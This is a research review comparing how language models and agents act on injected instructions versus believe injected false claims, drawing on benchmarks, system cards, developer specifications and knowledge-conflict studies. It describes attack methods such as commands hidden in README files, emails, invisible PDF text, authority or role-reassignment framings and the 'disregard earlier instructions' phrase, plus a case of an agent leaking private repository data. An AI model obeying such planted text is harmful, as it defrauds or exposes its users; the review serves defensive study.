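# Injected instructions and injected claims: which ones language models act on, which they believe, and why

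## Instructions, claims and the text a model reads

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained to continue conversations. An agent is such a model that can also operate software, for instance to browse the web, handle email or work with a company's files. Assistants and agents read a lot of text that neither their user nor their developer wrote. This text may contain instructions for the model or claims that may be false.

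Security researchers have concentrated on commands planted in the text a model reads. Other researchers have studied false claims, mostly by giving a model a sentence that contradicts its prior knowledge, meaning the answer it would give from training alone. Together, these studies raise the question of whether models obey planted commands more readily than they accept planted claims, and what would explain any difference.

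The evidence is divided. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, 2026) gave 18 fairly small open models false statements in many phrasings and found imperative forms ("Remember that ...") among the most persuasive. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) found that ordinary commands hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of trials against all but one of the models they tested. Some models trained to resist such commands also refuse them but accept false statements. So the asymmetry is a hypothesis, and its direction may well differ between models.

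### One stream of text

The application joins a conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than giving the model separate documents, and the model answers by extending that sequence. The text the model reads before answering is its context, which includes the system prompt (standing text that sets up the assistant), the user's messages, tool outputs and notes retrieved from memory.

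Markers called role tags divide this sequence and label each stretch with a source. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for whoever built the application, user, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool. The application sets the role, not the model or the person whose words it labels.

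A tool is a program that the model can call. A message near the start of the context lists the available tools. To use one, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application runs the program, appends what it returns (the tool output) as a new message with the tool role, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. The program is often not the author of the tool output. When a mail program returns an email, for example, the tool label is accurate but gives almost no information about the text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and whether anyone vouched for it.

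Ye and colleagues describe a user tag as marking outside text that may be hostile and needs a response, an assistant tag as marking the model's own output, and a tool tag as marking outside content that the model should incorporate but never obey. The tags sit in the same stream as the text they label, so a sentence under a tool tag can steer the answer just as a user's sentence would, unless the model has learned to treat the two differently. Ye and colleagues argue that the model learns this badly, relying more on how a passage sounds than on its tag.

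A channel is the route by which text enters the model's context, such as the system prompt, a user message, tool output, a skill file (a document that an agent loads to learn how to do some kind of task) or memory. The channel doesn't always show who wrote the text. For example, a user who pastes an article into the chat sends someone else's words through the user channel. OpenAI addressed this case in 2025 by asking the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, and to treat it as if the user had put it in quotation marks. Memory can make authorship even harder to determine, since a note that an agent stored last week may have come from a web page.

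Injected text is text that someone other than the user or developer placed in the context. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as an attacker inserting instructions into the context of a user's agent, for example through a document or a page the agent visits. Security researchers call this route indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. Ye and colleagues define prompt injection by its effect, which is that low-privilege content usurps the authority of a higher-privilege role.

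Both definitions are designed for commands. Neither fits a false sentence well, even if the same attacker planted it on the same web page to move the same money, so we need two terms. An injected instruction is injected text that tells the model to do something. An injected claim is injected text that states something as fact without telling the model to do anything.

### A supplier's email

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to summarise an email from a supplier, and the agent can also edit the company's payment records. An intruder has got into the supplier's mailbox and written one passage of the email. The passage could be a command to change the account the company pays into. It could instead be a statement that the supplier's account has changed, with the new number, or a statement of policy that the supplier will accept payment only into the new account from next month.

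John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts the things people do with sentences into five classes. Two of these are directives, such as commands, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something, and assertions, which commit the speaker to something being the case. They differ in what Searle called direction of fit, which he illustrated with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record and can be corrected by changing it.

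An instruction, like the shopper's list, is neither true nor false, and the hearer either obeys it or doesn't. A claim is true or false whatever anyone does next, as the detective's record is.

An agent can therefore obey an email without believing it, or believe it without obeying. It might change the payment account as the email instructs but note in its summary that the request looks fraudulent, much as employees carry out orders they think are mistaken. Or it might believe that the account has changed but leave the payment records alone, because the clerk asked only for a summary. An experimenter who checked only the records would see that the first agent obeyed but miss that the intruder had deceived the second.

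Real sentences are less tidy than the theory, in at least three ways.

Commands contain claims. An instruction to pay a supplier at its new account assumes that the supplier has a new account. Linguists call this assumption a presupposition, and it survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, as Du and colleagues note in explaining why they included presuppositions among their phrasings. An agent could therefore refuse to make the payment but still believe that the supplier has a new account, and nobody would find out until someone asked it where the supplier banks.

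Grammar is also a poor guide to a sentence's purpose. One of Du and colleagues' examples, "Remember that London is the capital of France", is an imperative, but about the only way to comply with it is to accept a claim. If it influences a model more than the bare statement does, that is evidence about how imperative wording affects belief, not about whether the model would carry out an order to do something.

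The policy version of the email is the third case, and probably the most common in practice. It is a claim that can be true or false, since the supplier may or may not have that policy. It also sets out what anyone who wants to pay the supplier must do, so an agent that believes it and has a payment to make needs no further instruction. Many working documents, such as installation guides, company rules and skill files, also describe how things are done and direct the reader to do them that way. Such procedural content (text that sets out how to do something, including steps, rules and worked examples) does not sort cleanly into instructions and claims, so researchers who classify it as one or the other in an experiment should tell their readers.

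The user's task also matters. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to do what the document says. They argue that no one can classify an injection from its wording alone, without knowing the user's task and the rules of the surrounding system. A good summary of the clerk's email can therefore mention the request to change accounts. The intruder would gain only from the change itself, or from a summary that tells the clerk as fact that the account is now different.

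### What it could mean for a model to believe something

Researchers can study injected claims without settling the dispute over whether language models have beliefs in the way people do. They still need something to measure, and there are at least four candidates.

The simplest test of whether a model believes a claim is whether it repeats the claim when asked. For example, the clerk asks for the supplier's account number and the agent gives the new one. Du and colleagues use a stricter test with two yes-or-no questions. After reading that London is the capital of France, a model counts as having accepted the statement only if it answers no when asked whether Paris is the capital and yes when asked whether London is. The pair rules out models that say yes to everything, but it doesn't distinguish belief from playing along. Du and colleagues' phrasings include suppositions ("Suppose London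 is the capital of France"), and a model that then answers as if that were true may just be accepting the premise, as a person would.

Believing could instead mean using the claim in later reasoning, when nobody has asked about it. Suppose that a week later the clerk tells the agent to prepare the month's payments. The agent believes the claim in this sense if it puts the new account number in the payment file. This is the test that matters for fraud, and its result can differ from the agent's answer to the simple question. An agent may say that the account has changed and then pay the old one, because it copies numbers from the ledger. It may also cautiously attribute the news to the email in its summary and later fill in the new number without comment.

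A third sense is persistence, or whether the model keeps a claim when challenged. For example, the clerk objects that the ledger shows a different account, and the agent either keeps the email's number or gives it up. Such results need a baseline, because some models abandon nearly any claim under pushback, including correct ones. A model's dropping an injected claim is informative only when compared with how the same model treats its prior knowledge under the same objection.

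Finally, the model might represent the claim internally as true, whatever it goes on to write. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It is hard to know which feature a probe has learned to detect. Ye and colleagues faced this problem when they built probes for roles. In ordinary conversations, user text has a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn either feature. They therefore wrapped identical passages in each of the different tags, so that only the tag differed. Probes for truth need similar care, because true sentences also tend to be familiar and a probe could score well by detecting familiarity alone.

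A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so "the model believed the email" is incomplete unless we specify which test it passed. Most of the difference between two studies of false claims might come from their using different tests.

### What developers intend

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The chain of command, which ranks who may give orders, seems to be intact. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that it "remains fundamentally unchanged". The list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties, which the 2025 edition gave as an example under misaligned goals.

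The 2025 edition stated explicitly that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs "have no authority by default", and that the model must treat any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has nearly the same rule. It distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users) from everything else in a conversation, such as documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should treat instructions in that other material as information, not commands. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to act on its principals' guidance.

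OpenAI also ranks sources by trust, with system first, then developer, user and tool. This is not quite the same as giving tool outputs no authority, because a ranking, read literally, only determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. The clerk's request for a summary doesn't conflict with a command to change the payment account, since an agent could do both. A model that had learned only which source to prefer in a conflict might do both. The rule that tool outputs have no authority covers this case because it applies even when there is no conflict.

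Neither company wants its models to ignore everything a tool returns. The 2025 Model Spec let users delegate authority, even implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains how to work with the code. For instructions in tool outputs generally, the model was to ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that were clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious harm. In other cases it was to make its best guess and say so prominently. It was also to trust a file of instructions in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and not to trust a random web page at all. If the clerk had written "do whatever the supplier asks", the command in the email would have had some delegated authority, but the model should still have asked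 before changing the bank details.

Under these rules, a model treats an injected instruction as information, namely that the email contains a request to change the account. The rules don't settle how much a model should believe an email that contains only information, and the guidance on that is a matter of degree. Anthropic suggests that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and be sceptical of unreliable websites. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October edition added a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools.

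The guidance on claims probably cannot be as firm as the guidance on commands, because an agent that believed nothing its tools returned could not do even simple tasks such as reporting the weather. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about defences that block untrusted sources altogether, since those sources may hold information that the task requires.

So developers want models to refuse nearly all injected instructions but to judge injected claims case by case. A model that did both perfectly would refuse an emailed instruction to change the account, but might still believe a convincing enough emailed claim that the account had changed. If hardening (training a model to resist injected instructions) produces models that refuse commands and accept false statements, the developers' own goals may partly explain that pattern.

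All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, warn that Claude may not always live up to it.

### Two rates that do not compare

Studies of injected instructions usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. If an attacker wants an agent to change a payment account, and the agent does so in 40 out of 100 trials, the rate is 40%.

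Studies of false claims often report a context-following rate instead. Let C be the number of answers that agree with the context and M the number that agree with prior knowledge, M standing for memory. The rate is

C / (C + M)

and answers that agree with neither drop out. Take 100 trials in which a model reads that London is the capital of France. If it answers London 20 times and Paris 30 times, and in the other 50 trials refuses, hedges or names some other city, then C is 20, M is 30, and the context-following rate is 20/50, or 40%.

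The command prevailed in 40 trials out of 100 and the false claim in 20. Both rates are 40% only because they have different denominators: the command's attack success rate is divided by all trials, and the claim's rate by only some of them. Divided by all trials, the claim's rate would be 20%, so the matching figures don't show that the model obeys as often as it believes.

The two rates also have different baselines. Agents hardly ever redirect a supplier's payments unprompted, so the attack success rate without an injection is about zero, and 40% is a large effect. Suppose, though, that a study computes the context-following rate from pairs of yes-or-no questions like Du and colleagues'. A model that answered at random would give answers that count as accepting the claim in a quarter of pairs, answers that count as keeping prior knowledge in another quarter, and contradictory answers in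 the rest. The rate excludes contradictory pairs, so it would be 50%, and a result of 40% would be below chance.

Ye and colleagues counted an attack on an agent as successful only if the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. That takes several correct steps, so an agent that tried to obey but got one wrong would be counted as having resisted. Developers also train models to refuse this sort of act. Saying that London is the capital of France, by contrast, takes one word and harms nobody. A gap between the two rates could therefore reflect the difficulty or harmfulness of the task rather than the difference between commands and statements.

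The context-following rate is meaningless for the supplier's email. No model learned this supplier's account number in training, so M is zero, and the rate is 100% as soon as one answer gives the new number, even if the other 99 decline to give any. The old number is in the company's ledger, which the agent also reads as context, so the conflict is between two pieces of context from different sources.

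A matched comparison would show whether instructions and claims differ in their effect. It keeps the content, the channel and the outcome measure fixed and varies only whether the text gives an instruction or makes a claim. With the supplier's email, the outcome measure might be the account number that the agent enters on the next payment, tallied across all trials.

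## How often injected instructions are followed

Most studies of injected text test only commands. They give a sense of how often models obey and how much that rate changes when the command stays the same but something else varies, but they can't show whether claims would be more or less effective.

### From the first benchmarks to the 2026 system cards

Greshake and colleagues defined indirect prompt injection in 2023. On the InjecAgent benchmark (Zhan et al., 2024), which has 1,054 test cases, GPT-4 followed instructions planted in tool outputs in 24% of trials, as Rashidi notes in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). The AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti et al., 2024) combined user tasks with attackers' goals in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and workplace chat.

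Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported Claude Fable 5.1's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked from public competitions because they worked on many models. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

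These rates depend heavily on the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic's September card gave 4.8% for the same model. The reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which probably explains most of the difference.

They also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, though not in the way one might guess. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 against a model from late 2025. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

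1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.7%, that comes to 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The real figure for 100 attempts is far lower, so the attempts can't be independent with the same odds of success. Presumably the model follows the injected instructions within a few attempts in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so the average doesn't describe either group of scenarios well.

Tests with fixed attacks also tend to underestimate a model's vulnerability, because real attackers can adjust. Anthropic's card therefore includes an adaptive attacker, a program that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran on the same scenarios against newer ones. With 200 attempts per scenario, 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 worked, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When probes scanned tool results for injected instructions, it succeeded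 in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target or try 200 times unnoticed.

One model therefore has an attack success rate of 0.1%, 9% or 78%, depending on whether we count single attempts from a fixed collection, attempts by a trained adaptive attacker, or scenarios in which that attacker eventually succeeded. The ranking of models also changes, with Opus 5 doing worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed attacks but better against the adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking.

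### Where the text sits

System cards show large differences between settings. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface, because an agent using a graphical interface also does different tasks from one writing code.

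Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, isolated the effect of an injected command's location. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office workflows and general tool use, in which an agent reads many sources, and planted the same command in one source at a time. Scripts checked whether the agent had carried out the command. The rates count only trials in which the agent had read the command, so a source doesn't look safe merely because agents seldom open it.

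The coding results for GPT-5.4 show the effect most clearly. For three of the seven commands, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model carried out the command. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also put the commands at the end of the user's own prompt and in a tool description, the text that tells the model what a tool does.

| Location of the command | List every file | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file |
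|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| README file | 86 | 79 | 17 |
| TODO file | 61 | 59 | 0 |
| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 |

Averaged over all seven commands, GPT-5.4 obeyed a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as a code or data file. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first two columns. GPT-5.4 rarely obeyed the other four commands, such as one to delete a system file, whichever file they were in. The order reversed for one of these four, a command to write a discriminatory scholarship-selection function, which GPT-5.4 obeyed in 10% of trials when it was in a code file and never when it was in the README.

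Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, though they acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not anything like trust inside the model. Attackers benefit from the pattern, but part of it may be behaviour that developers want. README and TODO files contain steps to follow, and OpenAI, in its 2025 Model Spec, expected a coding assistant to follow a project's README. Listing files and adding a database function also look like ordinary software tasks, whereas copying the account file doesn't.

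The effect was weaker in the office tasks. One check, of 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4, varied the order in which the agent read four sources, and the order mattered little. The source mattered somewhat more, with rates ranging from 6.9% for Slack messages to 1.4% for Jira tickets (descriptions of work to be done), but the 95% confidence intervals for even those two overlap slightly.

The position of a command within a source affected how often models obeyed it in some settings. GPT-4o obeyed 51% of commands at the end of a source in the tool-use tasks and 40% of those at the start, but for GPT-5.4 in coding the figures were 13.0% and 12.6%. Rashidi compared commands placed in successive tool outputs. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 12 of 20 commands in the first output, 4 of 20 in the second and 2 of 20 in the third, but in 13 of the 20 trials at each of the later positions, the agent finished before it reached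 the command. When it did reach the command, it obeyed 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, which is too few trials to say whether position itself matters.

Differences between models are larger than most of these. With the fixed wording, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 obeyed 0.6% of the commands it read in coding tasks and none in office tasks or tool use. Opus 5 obeyed 2.6% in office tasks and none in coding or tool use. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 67% in coding, 65% in office tasks and 19% in tool use. Models also differ in which sources they obey most often. In tool use, GPT-4o was most likely to obey commands in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most likely to obey commands in shared documents and calendar entries.

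A rate near zero may depend as much on the wording of the injected commands as on the model. GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of the fixed commands in tool-use tasks. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to write the injected text, a third of its attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30 test cases, while three standard templates in the same locations failed every time. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 got their near-perfect scores on tests that used only fixed wording.

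Agents usually ignored the injected commands that they read but did not carry out. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% of these commands and explicitly rejected the other 33%. GPT-4o rejected fewer than 1% of those it did not carry out, and tried but failed to obey another 18%. Ignored commands are hard to interpret because the model may have recognised an attack without mentioning it, or may have thought the text was irrelevant to its task.

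### How the command is framed

Rashidi also varied the framing of a command while keeping the requested action and its target the same. GPT-4o-mini went through 20 scenarios once with each of four framings, always with the command in the first tool output. It obeyed in 5 scenarios when the command was a plain request, 11 when it was presented as helpful to the user, 12 when it was presented as an official order, and 15 when it assigned the model a new role.

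With only twenty trials per framing, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47% for the plain request and from about 53% to 89% for the new role. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but compared each framing only with the official order, whose rate was near the middle. The smallest p-value was 0.054, for the plain request. Applying the same test (Fisher's exact test) to the two extremes, the plain request and the new role, gives about 0.004, so framing probably did matter for this model in these scenarios. How much it matters elsewhere is unknown. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Rashidi tested only with the official order, never followed the command, partly because it made few tool calls and so didn't always reach it.

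The three more successful framings each add a claim to the command. An official order implies that someone in authority wrote it, a helpful one implies that the user will benefit, and a new role implies that the model's situation has changed. If the model obeyed more often because it accepted those claims, some of the obedience a benchmark measures depends on belief. The experiment can't confirm this because the framings also differ in length and insistence.

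Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, found something similar with instructions that were not attacks. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs of contradictory formatting rules, such as to answer only in English and only in French. Given one rule alone, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When one rule was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the models followed the system prompt's rule over the user's in only 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. Attributing a rule to an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. The models date from 2024, and developers have since worked on this weakness, but the result fits Ye and colleagues' argument that how a passage sounds can outweigh its role tag.

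A show of authority doesn't always help the attacker. The best-known trick in prompt injection is to tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and InjecAgent has a version of each attack that adds such a phrase. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested this trick on Jev, a commercial model that writes no text. Given a situation and a list of permitted actions, Jev picks one and reports a probability for each. Wu and Lim rebuilt 510 InjecAgent cases in this form, one for each combination of 30 attacker goals and 17 user requests. In each case, Jev could finish the user's task, use the user's tool again or use the tool the attacker wanted.

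In a first run, the original attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's tool by 0.043, but Jev chose that tool in only 9 of the 510 cases. Wu and Lim then ran each case five times in several wordings. Adding a phrase that told the model to disregard earlier instructions lowered the average probability of the attacker's tool by 0.032 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.060). Jev chose the attacker's tool in 51 of 2,550 calls with the plain request and never with the added phrase. Excluding a single goal, about dispatching emergency services, reduced the drop to 0.020.

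Announcing that the planted text was important also lowered the average, but only by 0.006. Claiming that the text was directly related to the surrounding material raised the average by 0.003, well below the 0.02 that Wu and Lim had decided in advance would matter in practice.

Jev's behaviour is not a reliable guide to that of chat models. Wu and Lim note that the same override phrase strengthens attacks on some generative agents. The phrase may have backfired on Jev because it has become a familiar sign of an attack, but the experiment doesn't test that. The experiment does show that more forceful wording isn't always more effective, and that the result of comparing commands with claims could depend on which commands the experimenter picks.

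### Commands that fit the user's task

An agent can follow some injected commands, such as the one in the supplier's email, and still complete the user's task. Chang and colleagues call these injections task-preserving, and they call injections that leave the user's task undone or done wrongly task-disrupting. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. A command to send the attacker a copy as well is task-preserving, while a command to send the report to the attacker instead is task-disrupting.

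They separately label whether an injection is on the same topic as the user's task. In one publicly documented case, a user asked an agent to deal with an issue someone filed in a public code repository. The issue contained a command that led the agent to publish information from private repositories while it worked on the fix. The injection was on-topic and task-preserving, and the user would have seen the requested work get done.

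One would expect models to follow injected commands more readily when they can also complete the user's task, because they don't have to choose between the two. The evidence for this is only indirect. Guo and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of cases, and the agent still scored 88.9% on the users' own tasks, the same as without any injection. This doesn't show that the agent obeyed because it could still complete those tasks. Jev, by contrast, had to pick one action, so choosing the attacker's tool meant not finishing the user's task at that step. That may be part of why it so rarely chose the attacker's tool. A direct test would keep the attacker's goal fixed and vary only whether the command adds to the user's task or replaces it, as in the example of the report.

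A small demonstration in Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026) illustrates the first kind. Howard gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version of the quiz PDF also contained text that was invisible on the page but extractable by software. The hidden text included a sixth algebra problem and several requests addressed to AI systems, including one to identify the model and one involving a cryptographic signature.

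Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither visibly complied with the requests aimed at AI systems. Claude noted that the problem wasn't on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the extra problem. With the ordinary PDF, neither produced a sixth answer. Howard ran each model once per version, so the results illustrate the behavior but can't show how often it happens.

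It is also unclear whether solving the sixth problem counts as following an injected instruction. The problem was worded as an instruction to solve an equation, but the user had asked for answers to the whole quiz. A model that believed the quiz had six problems would have solved all six because of the user's request alone.

The larger studies have the same ambiguity, because none of them tests injected text that only makes a claim. GPT-5.4 listed every file in 86% of trials when a README told it to, but we can't infer from this how often it would have done so if the README had merely stated that the project keeps an inventory of its files. Similarly, Opus 5 almost never followed planted commands, but that result doesn't show whether it would repeat a false account number from the same page.

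## How often false claims in the context are believed

Most research on false claims uses knowledge-conflict experiments. The experimenter checks that a model answers a factual question correctly, shows it a text that contradicts the answer, and asks the question again. If the new answer matches the text, the model has followed the context over its prior knowledge. The text is usually presented as a document the user wants the model to read. These experiments therefore measure how models treat false text in general, and only indirectly how they treat text that a stranger has planted.

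### The early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the usual form of this design in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, replaced the answer throughout the passage, and asked again. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". Overall, a model trained on the Natural Questions dataset gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%.

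These rates depended on how the models were trained. Longpre and colleagues trained theirs with passages from a search program, which didn't always contain the answer, so relying on memory could sometimes help. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, trained models with many passages per question. On Natural Questions, less than 3.6% of the answers that matched either the original or the altered version came from memory.

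Swapping a name in a passage also leaves clues to the original answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the American capital to London in a passage that also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch.

The researchers first asked a model a question without any document and had it write out the relevant background from memory. They then picked a wrong answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also gave the model its own background passage and dropped any question on which its answer changed. In the test, the model chose between its original answer, the false one and "uncertain".

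When given only two false passages, ChatGPT kept its original answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding uncertain answers. When given one false passage and one supporting its original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. With two false passages and one supporting passage, GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time. So these models gave up their own answers easily when nothing in the context supported them. But the prompt told them to answer from the evidence supplied, so some of these changes came from following that instruction rather than believing the false passages.

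In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and varied how wrong the accompanying document was. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The models adopted larger errors less often. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of an antipsychotic drug was 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

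### Results from 2026

Newer models are still not hard to mislead in this way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote some work. The questions were divided equally into three groups by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month. The experiment put one false sentence before each question, with no source or supporting detail.

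In a second version, the model first answered the question unaided. The user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of all trials in which the model adopted the false answer, for the most obscure and most famous subjects.

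| Model | False sentence alone: obscure | Famous | After answering first: obscure | Famous | Told to use own knowledge: obscure | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 39.4 |
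| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 27.3 |

GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right unaided and Claude 52%, so the models often didn't know the answers. But ignorance can't explain the results of another version, which reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message. There, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 98.2% of cases where it had been right and 98.3% where it had been wrong.

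The results for the third version suggest that when GPT-5.5 gives the false answer, it may be answering a question about the false sentence without believing it. When told to use its own knowledge, it gave the false answer in only 5 of 100 trials. That instruction would not have helped if the false sentence had replaced what the model knew. When someone states that a certain person directed a film and immediately asks who directed it, the natural reading is that the question is about the statement.

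Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that the wording of a question can greatly affect whether a model follows its memory or a false statement in the context. They gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. On average, the models favored the real capital only 30% of the time. For one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often it favored the remembered answer by 95 percentage points, with the false statement unchanged. A context-following rate therefore describes a model only when reported with the question used to measure it.

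Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used harder facts and checked that the models knew them. They used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article arguing for a plausible wrong answer. Most answers followed the article, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to what they already knew more often than the others.

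Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses included a warning to the user that the text conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The psychology articles misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the open models often noted a conflict while reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. An experimenter who saw only the final answers would overestimate how fully these models had accepted the articles.

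### Why prior knowledge should matter

Suppose a model weighed claims as probability theory prescribes. Let p be the probability it gives a claim before reading a source, and suppose the source is k times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The source multiplies the odds, p to 1 − p, by k, and the probability becomes

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k at 20, a claim held at 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99 and moves to 20 to 99, or about 17%. The same source would move a claim held at 50% from even odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. "London is the capital of France" should start far below 1%, so a reader who reasoned this way would barely change their belief in it.

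An invented order number can be as credible as its source, even though any particular eight-digit number has a prior probability of about one in 100 million. The low prior is offset because a mistaken source would hardly ever state that particular number. Suppose there are N possible numbers, and the source gives the right one with probability r and otherwise any of the wrong ones with equal probability. The prior odds that a given number is true are 1 to N − 1. The source is r(N − 1)/(1 − r) times as likely to state the number if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying the two gives odds of r to 1 − r, so the reader should believe the number with probability r. An order number from a source that is right 95% of the time is therefore as credible as the claim held at 50%.

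The formula is an idealisation. These experiments don't show that models calculate it, and the share of trials in which a model repeats a claim is not the probability it assigns to the claim. Still, some of the formula's predictions about familiar and unfamiliar facts hold.

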